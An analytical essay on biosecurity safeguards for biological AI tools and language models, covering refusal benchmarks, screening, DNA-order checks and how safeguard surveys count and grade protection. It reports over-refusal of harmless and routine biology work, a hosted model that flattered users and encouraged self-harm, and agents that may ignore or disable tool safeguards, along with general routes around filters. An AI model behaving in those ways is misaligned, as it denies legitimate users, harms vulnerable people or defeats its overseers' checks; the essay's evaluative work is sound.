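When a company runs an LLM on its own computers, a request can go through up to four checks.

The first is trained refusal, which is part of the model itself. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection trained refusal into Beam, an open-weight LLM. One model, given Reflection's safety policy, wrote several replies to each request, and another discarded any reply that helped with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Reflection trained a version of Beam on the remaining replies without the policy, so that the model would learn to apply the principles unprompted. It then rewarded correct behavior on new prompts, with five harmful prompts for every harmless one. In Reflection's own tests, the reward stage raised refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% but cut answers to harmless ones by 10.5%. A later stage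 of training reversed about half of the increase in refusals and nearly all of the drop in answers to harmless requests.

The second check is a classifier, usually a separate language model, that estimates how likely a request is to be harmful. If the estimate is above a threshold the company sets, the LLM doesn't answer. A lower threshold blocks more of the dangerous requests, but also more harmless ones, such as students' questions about vaccines.

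A classifier that screens the answer works the same way. It is useful because a harmless-looking request can still lead to an answer with hazardous details.

The last check is account-level monitoring, in which the company looks at a user's requests over time. The Frontier Model Forum says that this can reveal a systematic search for weapons information even if no single request sets off a filter. It also warns that monitoring is hard to do without invading privacy or flagging ordinary research.

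Of the four, only trained refusal is in the weights, so someone who downloads an LLM gets none of the other checks. The Forum notes that refusal training may be less robust in open-weight models. "Has screening" can therefore mean four layers for a hosted LLM and one fairly weak layer for a downloaded one.

### How BioTIER tests refusal

Epoch's survey doesn't cover how well a safeguard works, but for LLMs a benchmark from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio provides some of that information. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe 542 prompts that 15 specialists with PhDs wrote by hand. Each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. The prompts fall into three sets:

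| Set | Prompts | What a model should do |
|---|---:|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance: a narrow range of the most dangerous topics | 249 | Refuse all general users |
| Biomedical dual-use research: legitimate work with notable potential for misuse | 149 | Refuse the public, but answer verified researchers |
| Related Biology: harmless questions | 144 | Answer everyone |

The test treats the user as a member of the public, so a model should refuse all 398 prompts in the first two sets. The harmless set is included because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. This set is deliberately difficult, as ten of its 24 themes are close to dangerous ones. Those ten cover general or widely known information about subjects such as virology and biosafety.

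Marshall and colleagues gave each prompt to 52 LLMs ten times, with no earlier conversation. If the company's service blocked the request, they counted that as a refusal. Otherwise, three small LLMs voted on whether the reply contained the specific thing the user wanted. A full answer with a warning counted as an answer, and general background in place of the requested details counted as a refusal. The three graders agreed on about 96% of the replies.

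The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the 398 dangerous prompts. The best open-weight model refused 47.1%. The models varied much less on harmless questions, answering between 76.3% and 100% of them, and most answered more than 98%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most cautious model on the dangerous prompts, but it also answered only 76.3% of the 144 harmless ones, refusing about 34. Most of those refusals concerned themes close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous, so a biology student with ordinary questions would probably encounter few of them, though a researcher who studies viruses might encounter many.

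Refusing more dangerous prompts doesn't always mean refusing many more harmless ones. Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in May 2026 and again on July 2. It refused 45.5% of dangerous prompts in the first test and 73.5% in the second, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. Google's service blocked none of the refused prompts in May but almost all of them in July, so Google had probably added a filter around the model. Between the same two tests, the refusal rate for dangerous prompts fell by 15 points for GPT-5.5 and 12 for Grok 4.20, and hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.8. A coder who worked from the documents published with each model would have missed all of these changes, so an entry about screening needs a date even more than an entry about a license does.

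BioTIER measures only whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether the answer is correct or would help anyone in a laboratory, so a low score doesn't show that a model's answers are dangerous. A model with a high score might still fail against a determined user, because the prompts are single messages in English and Marshall and colleagues didn't try to trick the models.

The benchmark also shows that a user refused by one model can turn to a more permissive one, which no single entry can capture. The most permissive model answered 95% of the dangerous prompts by itself. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. This is a fair point about information, but the permissive models were mostly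 older, smaller or open-weight, and their answers may also be worse.

### One model, several scores

The 47.1% for open-weight models is out of date. Reflection ran BioTIER on 13 open models for its November 2026 report. Muse Glimmer, a small model that Meta released in August (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026), had the highest refusal rate, at 77.1%. Beam refused 64.6% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused 61.3%. The other ten refused 35.9% or less. All 13 answered at least 97% of the harmless questions.

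GPT-OSS-120B refused 47.1% in SecureBio's run. The 14-point difference between the two teams' results is surprisingly large, since both used the March 2026 prompts. Reflection used three other LLMs as graders, including GPT-OSS-120B itself, and ran each prompt three times instead of ten. Its model settings may also have differed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* doesn't explain the gap, which is much larger than the 3.3 points between Beam and GPT-OSS-120B in Reflection's test.

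The figure a coder records also depends on the choice of test. On Reflection's own safety test, which covers many kinds of harm, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests. A coder could copy either 88.9% or 64.6% from the same document, but only the 64.6% figure is about biology.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compares models on 47 groups of three prompts, keeping the task the same within each group and changing only the biological risk. On its public leaderboard, nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts and would look about equally good by that measure alone, but their refusal of harmless prompts ranged from 3% to 91%.

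One open-weight model among those nine had refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous prompts in BioTIER. The difference in prompts could explain some of this. The way each team accessed the model could also contribute, because any company can host an open-weight model, with or without its own filter. GovAI therefore recommends that developers report on safeguards for each major way they offer a model, instead of once per model. A survey would then need several entries for a model that now has one.

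### Comparing sequences with a list

Protein and DNA models need a different kind of check, because a classifier trained on sentences can't tell much from a string of amino-acid letters. Usually, the developer compiles a list of hazardous proteins or genes, and a program lines up each new sequence with those on the list and measures how much of it matches. If a listed sequence contained the letters MKTAYIAKQR and the tool proposed MKTAYLAKQR, nine of the ten letters would match, an identity of 90%. Real comparisons cover hundreds or thousands of letters. If the identity is above a certain threshold, the program withholds the result or passes it to a person for review.

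Choosing the list and the threshold is hard. A dangerous bacterium shares most of its everyday proteins with harmless relatives, so a list of everything it makes would block much ordinary research. A list of only the parts that cause harm is better, but biologists don't always know which parts do.

Screening can also miss a hazardous sequence that looks unfamiliar. Proteins with different sequences can do the same job, and AI tools are good at finding them. Chan and colleagues mention a working fluorescent protein from ESM3 that was only 58% identical to the closest known one. They also mention another model that designed working lysozymes (enzymes that break down bacterial cell walls) with as little as 31% identity to natural proteins. These examples are harmless, but they show why similarity to listed sequences is an imperfect test of what a protein does. The Frontier Model Forum reports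 that upgraded screening programs can detect some AI-redesigned sequences of concern, and that the programs will have to keep improving as design tools do.

Some tools don't produce sequences. A structure predictor returns coordinates, so its developer would have to screen the sequence the user enters. The developer of a small-molecule generator would need to screen against a list of chemicals, such as those controlled under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

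Because all of these checks are separate programs, they protect a tool only while the developer runs the tool. A university group that publishes its model for download and runs no website has nowhere to put such a filter, so the 6% in Epoch's data is partly a result of how biologists share their work.

A group that runs a website might look for a ready-made classifier to screen any written requests, but it may struggle to find out how well one works. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, by the software company LatchBio, points out that the AI company Mistral released a safety classifier without disclosing how it performs on major biosecurity tasks. A survey coder would still have to record "yes" for screening if a website used such a classifier.

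### Agents that operate specialized tools

Suppose a biologist asks an agent to make an enzyme more stable in heat. The agent's LLM chooses a protein design tool, prepares the input, runs the tool and reads the proposed sequences before it replies. If an LLM company hosts the LLM, the company's screening applies to both the request and the results, so it may cover a design tool that has no screening of its own.

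The protection depends on how someone reaches the tool. For a downloadable enzyme design tool whose developer added no safeguard, there are at least three possibilities:

| Route to the tool | Screening during use |
|---|---|
| Running a downloaded copy directly | None |
| Through an agent built on a hosted frontier LLM | The LLM's trained refusal, plus any classifiers and monitoring by the LLM company |
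| Through an agent built on a downloaded LLM | At most, that LLM's trained refusal |

The tool has one row in a survey, and its safeguard entry is "None described" in every case. Epoch's database links each agent to the models it uses, so anyone with access to the safeguard data could check whether an agent's LLM has screening. But a user can connect a published tool to a new agent at any time without telling anyone.

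Screening by the LLM probably matters most for people who couldn't operate the tool without help. The Frontier Model Forum explains that biological tools often require users to work from a command line, prepare inputs correctly and interpret technical results, and that agents can take over much of this. An expert can do these things without the LLM, so its filters would not screen their requests.

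Screening may not reliably stop even beginners. Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, tested 16 combinations of an LLM and the software that turns it into an agent. They used 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that resemble real research but hide a hazard. The agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks, and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. LatchBio, which helped build the benchmark, reports that the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

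LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* argues that refusals follow the wording of a request rather than the biology behind it. LatchBio sells software to biologists and has an interest in fewer refusals, but this explanation fits how text classifiers work. It also suggests that a filter designed for conversation gives limited protection when the hazard is in a sequence or a data file.

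Better protection would have to monitor the agent's actions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, warning signs may be spread over many tool calls, pieces of code and data requests, so monitoring for agents should be distinct from monitoring for chatbots. The Forum also cites experimental work suggesting that safeguards inside individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them. *BioFirewall* (2026) proposes screening DNA designs within the agent system before anyone orders the DNA. In a survey, such a check would belong to neither the LLM nor the design tool.

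### Screening by companies that make DNA

A designed gene exists only as a file until someone makes the DNA. The same is true of most designed proteins, because biologists usually produce a protein by ordering DNA that encodes it and putting that DNA into cells. Many laboratories buy DNA from specialized companies. For each order, some of these companies compare the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and verify who the customer is and whether the stated purpose makes sense.

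The sequence comparison resembles the check that a tool's developer might run, but one DNA company's screening covers designs from hundreds of tools, including tools whose developers published the weights and did nothing else. The company doesn't need to know which tool produced a sequence, or whether the customer used AI at all. Customers can't avoid the check by downloading a tool, because they still have to order the DNA from the company.

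None of this appears in a survey of tools, which records only what each tool's developers did. A reader who sees "None described" for a thousand tools could easily forget that a later check exists for many of the designs those tools produce.

The later check, screening of DNA orders, also has gaps. In July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum noted that the law did not require screening and that not all companies did it. An open letter of June 2026 called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Chan and colleagues add that laboratories can increasingly make DNA on benchtop machines, which may bypass companies' screening. Most screening relies on similarity to known sequences, so it has trouble with unfamiliar designs, as do the filters on a tool's website.

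DNA screening also does not address some kinds of tool. A small-molecule generator produces chemical structures, which a chemist makes without ordering DNA. A tool that predicts how a known virus would behave may give a user dangerous knowledge without any order. Protein and genome design tools are the most likely to produce designs that must be ordered from a DNA company, so a survey could at least mark which of its tools have outputs that a person would need to order. The survey would need a separate figure for the strength of the screening, calculated as a share of DNA orders.

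## Whether the kinds of safeguard can be counted together

A survey that reports how many tools have "any safeguard" counts weak and strong safeguards the same. Two surveys of 100 tools each would both report 10% if ten developers in the first checked each user's identity and project before granting access, and ten in the second removed a handful of toxin sequences from their training data and then published the weights. The figure is a correct count of developers who did something, but many readers will take it as a measure of protection. It works as one only if the ten measures in one survey protect about as well as the ten in the other.

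### The four kinds compared

The table describes each kind of safeguard in its usual form.

| | Training-data exclusion | Access restriction | License terms | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it acts on | What the model learns | Who can run the tool or get the weights | What users may lawfully do | Individual requests and results |
| Whom it hinders most | People without the data or skill to fill the gap | People who can't pass the check, including some honest ones | Users with a job, reputation or money to lose | Users whose request or result resembles a known hazard |
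| Does it survive download of the weights? | Yes, until someone changes the model | No, apart from any promise not to share the copy | Legally yes, physically no | No, except for refusal trained into a language model |
| Can the developer update or withdraw it? | Only in a new version; old copies remain | Yes for a hosted tool; no for copies already shared | For new users, and sometimes for existing ones | Yes, at any time |
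| Can an outsider verify it? | Partly, by testing the model or reading the list of training data | The rule, yes; how strictly the developer applies it, rarely | The text, yes; whether users obey it, no | Partly, by sending test requests |

No kind of safeguard does best on every criterion. Screening is the easiest to update, but it no longer applies once a user downloads the tool. Data exclusion still applies to a downloaded model, but the developer can't correct a mistake in copies that other people already have.

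*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

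The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has a separate class, maintenance safeguards, for keeping safeguards up to date. System safeguards stop people with access from getting harmful behavior out of the system, access safeguards keep people who might misuse the system from getting access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. Epoch's codebook has no type for maintenance, so a filter that the developer revises every week gets the same entry as one unchanged for two years.

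Outsiders can test data exclusion most thoroughly when the model's weights are public, but that is also when users can most easily change the model. Screening is hard to test from outside because a convincing test of a sequence filter requires sending it hazardous sequences, which may break the website's terms of use.

### Three tools with one yes each

Suppose three developers train the same kind of protein design model. Without safeguards, the three would be equally capable.

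- Tool A has open weights. Its developer left the proteins of viruses that infect mammals out of the training data.
- Tool B runs only on its developer's website, where anyone can open an account. A program compares each design with a list of hazardous proteins and withholds close matches.
- Tool C is free to download, and its license forbids harmful use. The developer took no other measure.

A survey that accepts all three measures records three yeses. How much each one hinders misuse depends on the user.

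*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The trained scientist in this example works alone, can run and adapt models, and is willing to break rules. The institution is a university or company with specialist staff, plenty of computing power and lawyers. It keeps its contracts but might approve a reckless project.

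| User | Hindered most by | Then by | Least by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
| Trained scientist | Tool B | Tool A | Tool C |
| Institution | Tool C | Tool B | Tool A |

These rankings are judgments, and some are close. A novice may struggle to install Tool A, which also performs badly on the viruses its developer left out. Tool B is much easier to use. Carter and Butchello point out that an open model isn't necessarily accessible, because running it takes computing power and technical skill that a hosted interface supplies. Tool B's filter would probably still catch most of a novice's requests, which are likely to be for something well known. Tool C's license does almost nothing to stop a novice. A novice who fails with Tool C probably fails because the software is difficult to use, and nobody intended that difficulty as a safeguard.

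The scientist can run Tool A and may be able to make up for part of what it lacks. Tool B is harder to get around because the scientist cannot inspect or alter its filter and the developer may notice repeated attempts, though an unfamiliar design could still pass the filter.

For the institution, Tool C moves from last to first. Its lawyers will read the license, which covers any harmful use, including designs that Tool B's filter would miss because they aren't on its list. The institution is free to train Tool A further on viral proteins and has the staff to do it. But a secret weapons program would ignore Tool C's license, and the other two safeguards would only delay it.

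The rankings also depend on the hazard. For example, Tool A's exclusion does nothing about a bacterial toxin, while Tool B's list may include it. The rankings may also change as AI agents improve. The Frontier Model Forum reports that agents built on language models can already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level. This ability would remove much of the unintended difficulty that keeps novices from using Tool C.

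Chan and colleagues recommend reporting how much an AI system helps each group of users separately, because lone actors, organized groups, insiders and states gain different things from it. The same reasoning applies to safeguards. For instance, an insider may already have passed the checks that would stop others.

### Four scales

The yes/no count is the simplest scale. It requires a definition of a safeguard and a document to read. It can't distinguish between Tools A, B and C, and it gives a tool with one weak measure the same score as a tool with four strong ones.

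A survey could instead count the separate safeguards, or layers, on each tool. The coder would then need a rule for what makes a layer separate, because a filter on requests and a filter on results could count as one layer or two. A developer could also raise a tool's score by describing one measure as two. Tools A, B and C would still tie, because each has one layer.

Counting layers also assumes that they fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and sets out the arithmetic behind the recommendation. If one layer misses a dangerous request with probability *a*, another misses it with probability *b*, and they fail independently, both miss it with probability *a* × *b*. Two independent layers that each miss 10% of dangerous requests would together miss 1%, and a third would cut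 that to 0.1%.

If the layers tend to miss the same requests, the result is worse. With a correlation of *r* between their failures, the probability that both miss is

*ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

If two layers each miss 10%, together they miss 1% when *r* is 0, 5.5% when *r* is 0.5, and 10% when *r* is 1, in which case the second layer adds nothing.

There is good reason to doubt that safeguards fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training had made similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the task. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that seven safeguards for language models also did not fail independently,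 though much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others.

Counting two safeguards on a biological tool as two layers doesn't show whether they share a weakness. Suppose a developer uses one list of dangerous proteins both to filter the training data and to screen the results. A toxin missing from the list passes both layers. Combining the screen with an identity check would be better, because a gap in the list doesn't help anyone pass the identity check, but a leak of the weights would defeat both the screen and the check.

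Engineers often compare layered protection to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends such layers for general-purpose AI, but warns that they are unlikely to be enough alone, partly because the approach focuses on preventing accidents. A person planning misuse can look for the holes, trying several routes until one works.

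The third scale is an ordered grade, such as none, weak, moderate and strong. It requires an agreed order, which is possible within a single kind of safeguard. For example, Carter and Butchello's checks on users range from no check, to an institutional affiliation, to a confirmed identity with a scientific reason, to a documented project. Few people would dispute this order, because each step keeps most of the previous one and adds something.

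Safeguards of different kinds can't be ranked in a single order, because Tools A, B and C each come first for one user. A committee could decide that the novice matters most and grade accordingly, but the grades would then mislead a reader interested in institutions. Grades also encourage readers to add and average them, although two tools graded "weak" don't add up to one graded "moderate", and an average grade for a thousand tools has no clear meaning. Chan and colleagues use tiers to grade the risk of capabilities, not the strength of safeguards. They call these tiers a heuristic for governance and not "a validated quantitative scoring system".

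Measured effectiveness, the fourth scale, would tell a policymaker the most. Clymer and colleagues describe how the developer of a hosted AI assistant could measure it:

1. Experts choose a kind of harm and a kind of user, and write a set of requests that such a user would need answered.
2. A red team, paid to get past the safeguards, tries to obtain answers. The developer records how many requests each member gets answered and how long it takes.
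3. The developer adds the time that users would lose to measures tested separately, such as account bans.
4. A model combines these results with estimates of how long people would persist and how likely they would be to succeed. It compares the risk with the assistant available against the risk without it.
5. The developer repeats the tests after release and responds if the estimated risk approaches a limit set in advance.

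The unit of measurement is the user's time, which in principle puts different safeguards on one scale. If a filter delays a novice by 40 hours and an identity check by 200, the check is the stronger obstacle for that novice. But the reduction in risk also depends on how many people would give up after 40 hours. Clymer and colleagues would estimate that by surveying experts, so the final risk figure would depend partly on opinion.

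Their example is hypothetical, covers only novices, and excludes open-weight models. Extending it to biological tools would be hard. A red team can usually judge whether a chatbot has answered a question, but checking whether a designed protein works requires a laboratory, and making a hazardous one to test it would be unacceptable. The results may also stay private, since the AI Security Institute (AISI) accepts that developers need not share commercially sensitive details with everyone involved. AISI recommends continuous evaluation because users find new ways around safeguards, so a single figure in a survey would soon be out of date.

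### Whether access control comes first

If the kinds can't be added together, perhaps one of them deserves priority. In their September 2026 review, Chan and colleagues call access control "the most consequential of these layers", because it determines whether a developer can enforce the others. A developer can monitor users, withdraw a model or screen its results only while it controls the copy being used. They write that once the weights are public, "every safeguard discussed here becomes unenforceable".

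They add that because sequence models can't refuse requests, measures outside the model have to provide most of the protection, and those measures depend on control of access. Carter and Butchello made a similar argument in January 2026, describing managed access as the foundation for monitoring and built-in guardrails.

Two other papers also give priority to controlling who can use a tool, but for different reasons. *Know Your Scientist* argues that nobody can yet predict reliably what a new sequence will do, so checking the user is more promising than checking the content. *Restricted Release of Advanced Biological Models Safeguards Biosecurity*, a position paper, points out that only a small community of researchers has a legitimate need for the most advanced protein design models. Restricting these models would therefore inconvenience far fewer people than restricting a general chatbot.

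The dependence is real for screening and monitoring. But "unenforceable" is too strong for data exclusion, because knowledge left out of a model stays out without enforcement until someone adds it. Chan and colleagues themselves discuss weight locking, a technique meant to make an open model harder to retrain for restricted purposes, though they consider it only a supplement.

Casper and colleagues provide a basis for the broader objection that putting access first undervalues measures designed for open models. Besides careful selection of training data, they discuss training methods that make a model resist harmful changes, tests of what a modified model can do, staged release, and ways to trace where copies have gone. They include a technical safeguard only if it works for an open release and a user can't trivially switch it off, which rules out an output filter. A survey using that criterion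 would give Tool A a yes and Tool B a no, whereas a survey that put access first would favor Tool B.

Some evidence suggests that such measures work. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering the training data of language models reduced their scores to chance on fill-in-the-blank questions about a stand-in for dangerous biological knowledge, with only minor effects on their general abilities. Casper and colleagues note that one filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. In their view, research so far suggests that the effects of filtering last better when it removes data on a whole scientific field than when it removes data on a niche topic. They class the work on Evo 2 by Wei and colleagues as removing a niche topic, so the success with language models may not carry over to sequence models.

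The objection is also about incentives. Many academic groups will publish their model weights however a survey rates them. If only access restrictions earn much credit, those groups have little reason to filter their training data or test the resulting model, even though these may be the most useful steps they are willing to take.

Bloomfield and colleagues would start even earlier, by controlling access to the data. They argue that AI is becoming easier for everyone to use, while new biological data remain expensive and require expertise to produce, so the data may be the better place for control. On this view, Chan and colleagues are right that access matters most but apply the principle too late, after the model is trained.

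The argument for access control shows which measures depend on others, but not how much protection each one gives. An open, unmonitored website has the foundation that Carter and Butchello describe but no other safeguards. A survey should therefore record how users reach a tool as a condition on its other safeguards. For example, "Screens results; hosted only" is very different from "screens results; weights also public", where the screening is close to optional.

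### The case for a simple count

The yes/no count takes less work than the other scales. Two language models and a small team covered 1,196 tools, whereas the BioTIER test of refusals needed 15 specialists to write prompts that apply only to language models. The count is also easier to repeat than a red team exercise, whose results depend much more on who is in the team. Epoch AI published its prompts, so another team could apply them to the same papers and see where the answers differ.

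Counting safeguards requires no secret testing, because coders read what developers have already published and nobody has to find out how to defeat a safeguard. A malicious reader could use a table of measured effectiveness for a thousand tools to choose which ones to try first, so the table would probably have to be withheld.

Epoch AI says that it did not assess whether safeguards work, and that the presence of a safeguard is not evidence that a model can't cause harm. Its percentage therefore doesn't measure the share of tools that are protected.

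A simple count can also support a firm conclusion without any weighting. The share of tools with any documented safeguard is an upper limit on the share with a documented safeguard that works. If 3% of tools have a documented safeguard, then between 0% and 3% have one that works, whatever the relative value of filters and identity checks. If 60% had one, the range would be 0% to 60%, which is nearly useless. Treating all safeguards as equal therefore matters little while safeguards are rare, and more as they become common. The upper limit applies only to measures that the codebook recognizes and the coder finds.

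The count is least useful for measuring progress, because the total could double if more developers adopted whichever safeguard is easiest. Separate totals for each kind of safeguard, split by whether the weights are public, would show this with little extra work. Epoch AI already publishes part of this breakdown, and its database has a field for open weights.

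## Openness and the high-risk grade

The Global Risk Index doesn't appear to record safeguards, but it does assess how available each tool is. Its best-known figure, that 61.5% of the highest-risk tools are fully open source, doesn't by itself show that those tools are unprotected, because availability helps determine which tools get the highest grade and "open" has several meanings.

### How the Index grades a tool

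According to Zakaria, the team made a "landscape assessment" of the tools it had selected, then assessed each one and gave it a composite score. The landscape assessment covered facts such as a tool's release date, country of origin and potential for change. It also mapped tools onto a "risk chain", presumably the series of steps between planning an attack and carrying it out. The final 57 tools came from 24 countries.

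Each tool's grade comes from a two-part assessment. The first part covers misuse-relevant capabilities, meaning what the tool can do that would help someone cause harm. The second, "maturity and availability", covers roughly how finished the tool is and how easily outsiders can get it. The composite score combines the two and places the tool in one of three groups: "recommended action" (red), "consider action" (amber) or "no immediate action required" (green).

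Suppose two tools are equally good at redesigning proteins. One is a well-documented package that anyone can install, and the other is a prototype that runs only in the laboratory where a student wrote it. The package should get the higher composite score.

This makes sense for choosing which tools to examine first, since a prototype that nobody else can obtain can wait. Zakaria recommends urgent evaluations and red-teaming for the priority tools, so a red grade is best read as marking a tool to examine first. It doesn't mean that someone has tested the tool and found that it could help produce a weapon.

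Chan and colleagues grade capabilities similarly, combining misuse-relevant capability and accessibility with the potential consequences of misuse. Their tiers depend on context and can change. Under either scheme, a developer could raise a tool's grade by publishing its weights, without altering the tool.

### What one tool does to the percentages

The percentages look more precise than they are because they are based on small numbers. Of the 57 tools, 13 were red (23%), 15 amber (26%) and 29 green (51%). Eight of the 13 red tools (61.5%) were fully open source. Those eight made up about one in seven of all 57 tools.

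A single decision about a single tool can noticeably change the open share:

| Change | Fully open red tools | All red tools | Open share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (the published figure) | 8 | 13 | 61.5% |
| One open red tool turns out not to be fully open | 7 | 13 | 53.8% |
| One other red tool turns out to be fully open | 9 | 13 | 69.2% |
| One fully open red tool drops to amber | 7 | 12 | 58.3% |
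| One other red tool drops to amber | 8 | 12 | 66.7% |
| One fully open amber tool rises to red | 9 | 14 | 64.3% |
| One other amber tool rises to red | 8 | 14 | 57.1% |

Recoding one red tool's openness would move the figure by almost 8 percentage points, and regrading one tool would move it by about 3 to 5. Such changes are plausible. For example, a developer might publish a tool's weights but keep its training data private, and two careful assessors could disagree about whether that is "fully" open. Outsiders can't check the eight tools because the Index doesn't name the tools it graded.

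The position of the line between red and amber matters even more. If the team had also treated amber tools as high-risk, there would be 28 high-risk tools. Between 8 and 23 of them (29% to 82%) would be fully open, depending on how many of the amber tools are.

The 61.5% can still describe these 13 tools accurately, but it is an unreliable estimate for high-risk biological tools in general. Even if the 13 had been a random sample of such tools, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 82%. They weren't, so the real uncertainty is harder to quantify and probably larger.

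### Whether the open share is built in

If availability raises a tool's grade, the red group will contain more open tools than a group chosen for capability alone. For example, a hypothetical survey grades 60 tools, 30 open and 30 closed. Each half has ten tools of low capability, ten of medium and ten of high, so capability and openness are uncorrelated. A tool gets 0, 1 or 2 points for capability and one more if it is open, and it is graded red if it has two or more points.

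| Capability | Open tools | Closed tools |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 tools, 1 point | 10 tools, 0 points |
| Medium | 10 tools, 2 points (red) | 10 tools, 1 point |
| High | 10 tools, 3 points (red) | 10 tools, 2 points (red) |

There are 30 red tools, and 20 of them are open, or 67%. If the survey had instead graded tools on capability alone and made only the high-capability ones red, 10 of 20 would be open, or 50%. The difference of 17 points comes entirely from the scoring rule. (That 67% is close to 61.5% is an accident of the numbers chosen.)

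In the example, all the closed red tools have high capability, but only half of the open red ones do. A closed tool needs more capability to be graded red, so the open red tools are less capable on average. As a group, they are therefore not the most dangerous tools in the survey.

The correlation in the example is exactly zero, so a lack of correlation between capability and accessibility across the 57 tools wouldn't show that the open share is free of this effect. A correlation compares the two component scores across all 57 tools, while the 23% comes from the composite grade. The 61.5% describes how developers released the 13 tools picked out by that grade.

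A correlation near zero would suggest that developers of more capable tools don't hold them back any more than other developers do. That would be a finding on a different question from the 61.5%, and arguably a more worrying one.

Part of the open-source share among the Index's red tools almost certainly results from how the tools are graded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the red tools' high misuse potential to "dangerous capabilities and accessibility", then adds that 61.5% of them are fully open source, "making them accessible to potential malicious actors". It thus treats accessibility both as a reason for the grade and as a finding about the tools that received it.

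Five tools were graded red without being fully open, so full openness can't be a requirement for the grade, and availability can't have outweighed everything else. Openness may also raise a tool's risk grade indirectly, through maturity. A tool that anyone can download gets more users, who find bugs and publish tests, and assessors may then regard it as more mature.

The kind of tool could also matter. According to Manlangit and colleagues, protein engineering had more tools in need of immediate action than any other category in the Index. If protein engineers publish their models more often than other developers do, that would partly explain why the red group looks open.

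The 61.5% is also hard to interpret without the share of amber and green tools that were fully open. If 27 of those 44 tools were, their share would be 61.4%, and red tools would be no more open than the rest. If 35 were, red tools would be noticeably less open, and someone could argue that developers were already being careful. A small table counting the 57 tools by capability score and form of release would settle most of this without naming any of them.

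### What "open" can mean

Zakaria's presentation describes more than 60% of the red tools as "open source", while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls them "fully open source". The word "fully" matters because a developer can publish some parts of a tool and not others. The five red tools that aren't fully open may still have downloadable weights.

Programmers usually call software open source only if its license lets anyone use it for any purpose. The open version of ESM3 wouldn't qualify, since its license forbids commercial use. The license hardly matters for biosecurity, because a person planning harm can download the same file regardless. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository* uses "open weights" for models whose parameters people can download, and "open source" for models whose code they can read and modify.

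Epoch AI divides openness further. Its 2026 results have separate figures for four parts of a tool:

| Part | Share of the 1,196 tools | Approximate number | What it allows |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Inference code | 58% | 690 | Running the tool, for someone who has the weights |
| Training data | 46% | 550 | Seeing what the model learned from, and retraining it with suitable code |
| Training code | 28% | 335 | Repeating the training, given data and computing power |
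| Weights | 23% | 275 | Running or fine-tuning the tool, given code to run it |

The same database can therefore support two very different headlines, "Most biological AI tools are open" and "Fewer than a quarter of biological AI tools are fully open." At least 58% of the tools are open in some respect, because that many have open inference code. At most 23% are open in all four respects, because only 23% have open weights.

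The 23% for weights is probably too low, because Epoch recorded a form of access only if the paper mentioned it. If a paper mentions only that its code is on GitHub, but the GitHub page links to the weights, the database would not list the weights as open even though a biologist could download them. The same happens if a developer adds the weights after publishing the paper.

The gap between the figures suggests that this is common. At least 35% of the tools, or about 420, have open inference code but no recorded open weights. Code for running a model is of little use without the weights, so it would be odd for that many developers to publish only the code. Some of the 420 no doubt really do lack open weights. For example, an agent that calls another company's model has no weights of its own to release, and some developers expect users to train the model on their own data.

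The figures for code have a different weakness. Epoch's extraction prompt has only one value for code, "Open source", which it defines as publicly released training code. The results nevertheless give separate figures for training code and inference code, so the two were probably separated at another stage. This must have been difficult, because "our code is available" could refer to either kind or both, and often the only way to tell is to look at the files.

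The training data field is ambiguous too. The Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures, is the most common training dataset in the database, used by 159 tools. If a developer trained a model on it and released no data, a coder could record the data as open because anyone can get the structures, or leave the field blank because the developer released nothing. The codebook's definition, "training data is publicly released", fits either choice.

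The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes some biological tools as restricted to selected researchers and others as open-weight and widely accessible. The stronger claim that most biological tools are open-weight could be true despite Epoch's 23% figure. The share would pass half if roughly three-quarters of the 420 tools with open inference code also had downloadable weights that their papers didn't mention. Anyone relying on that claim would first have to check the repositories.

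Frontier LLMs are mostly closed, but they account for very little of the low share with open weights. Epoch's percentages imply that the database contains only about 22 of them, and excluding them would raise that share by less than half a percentage point.

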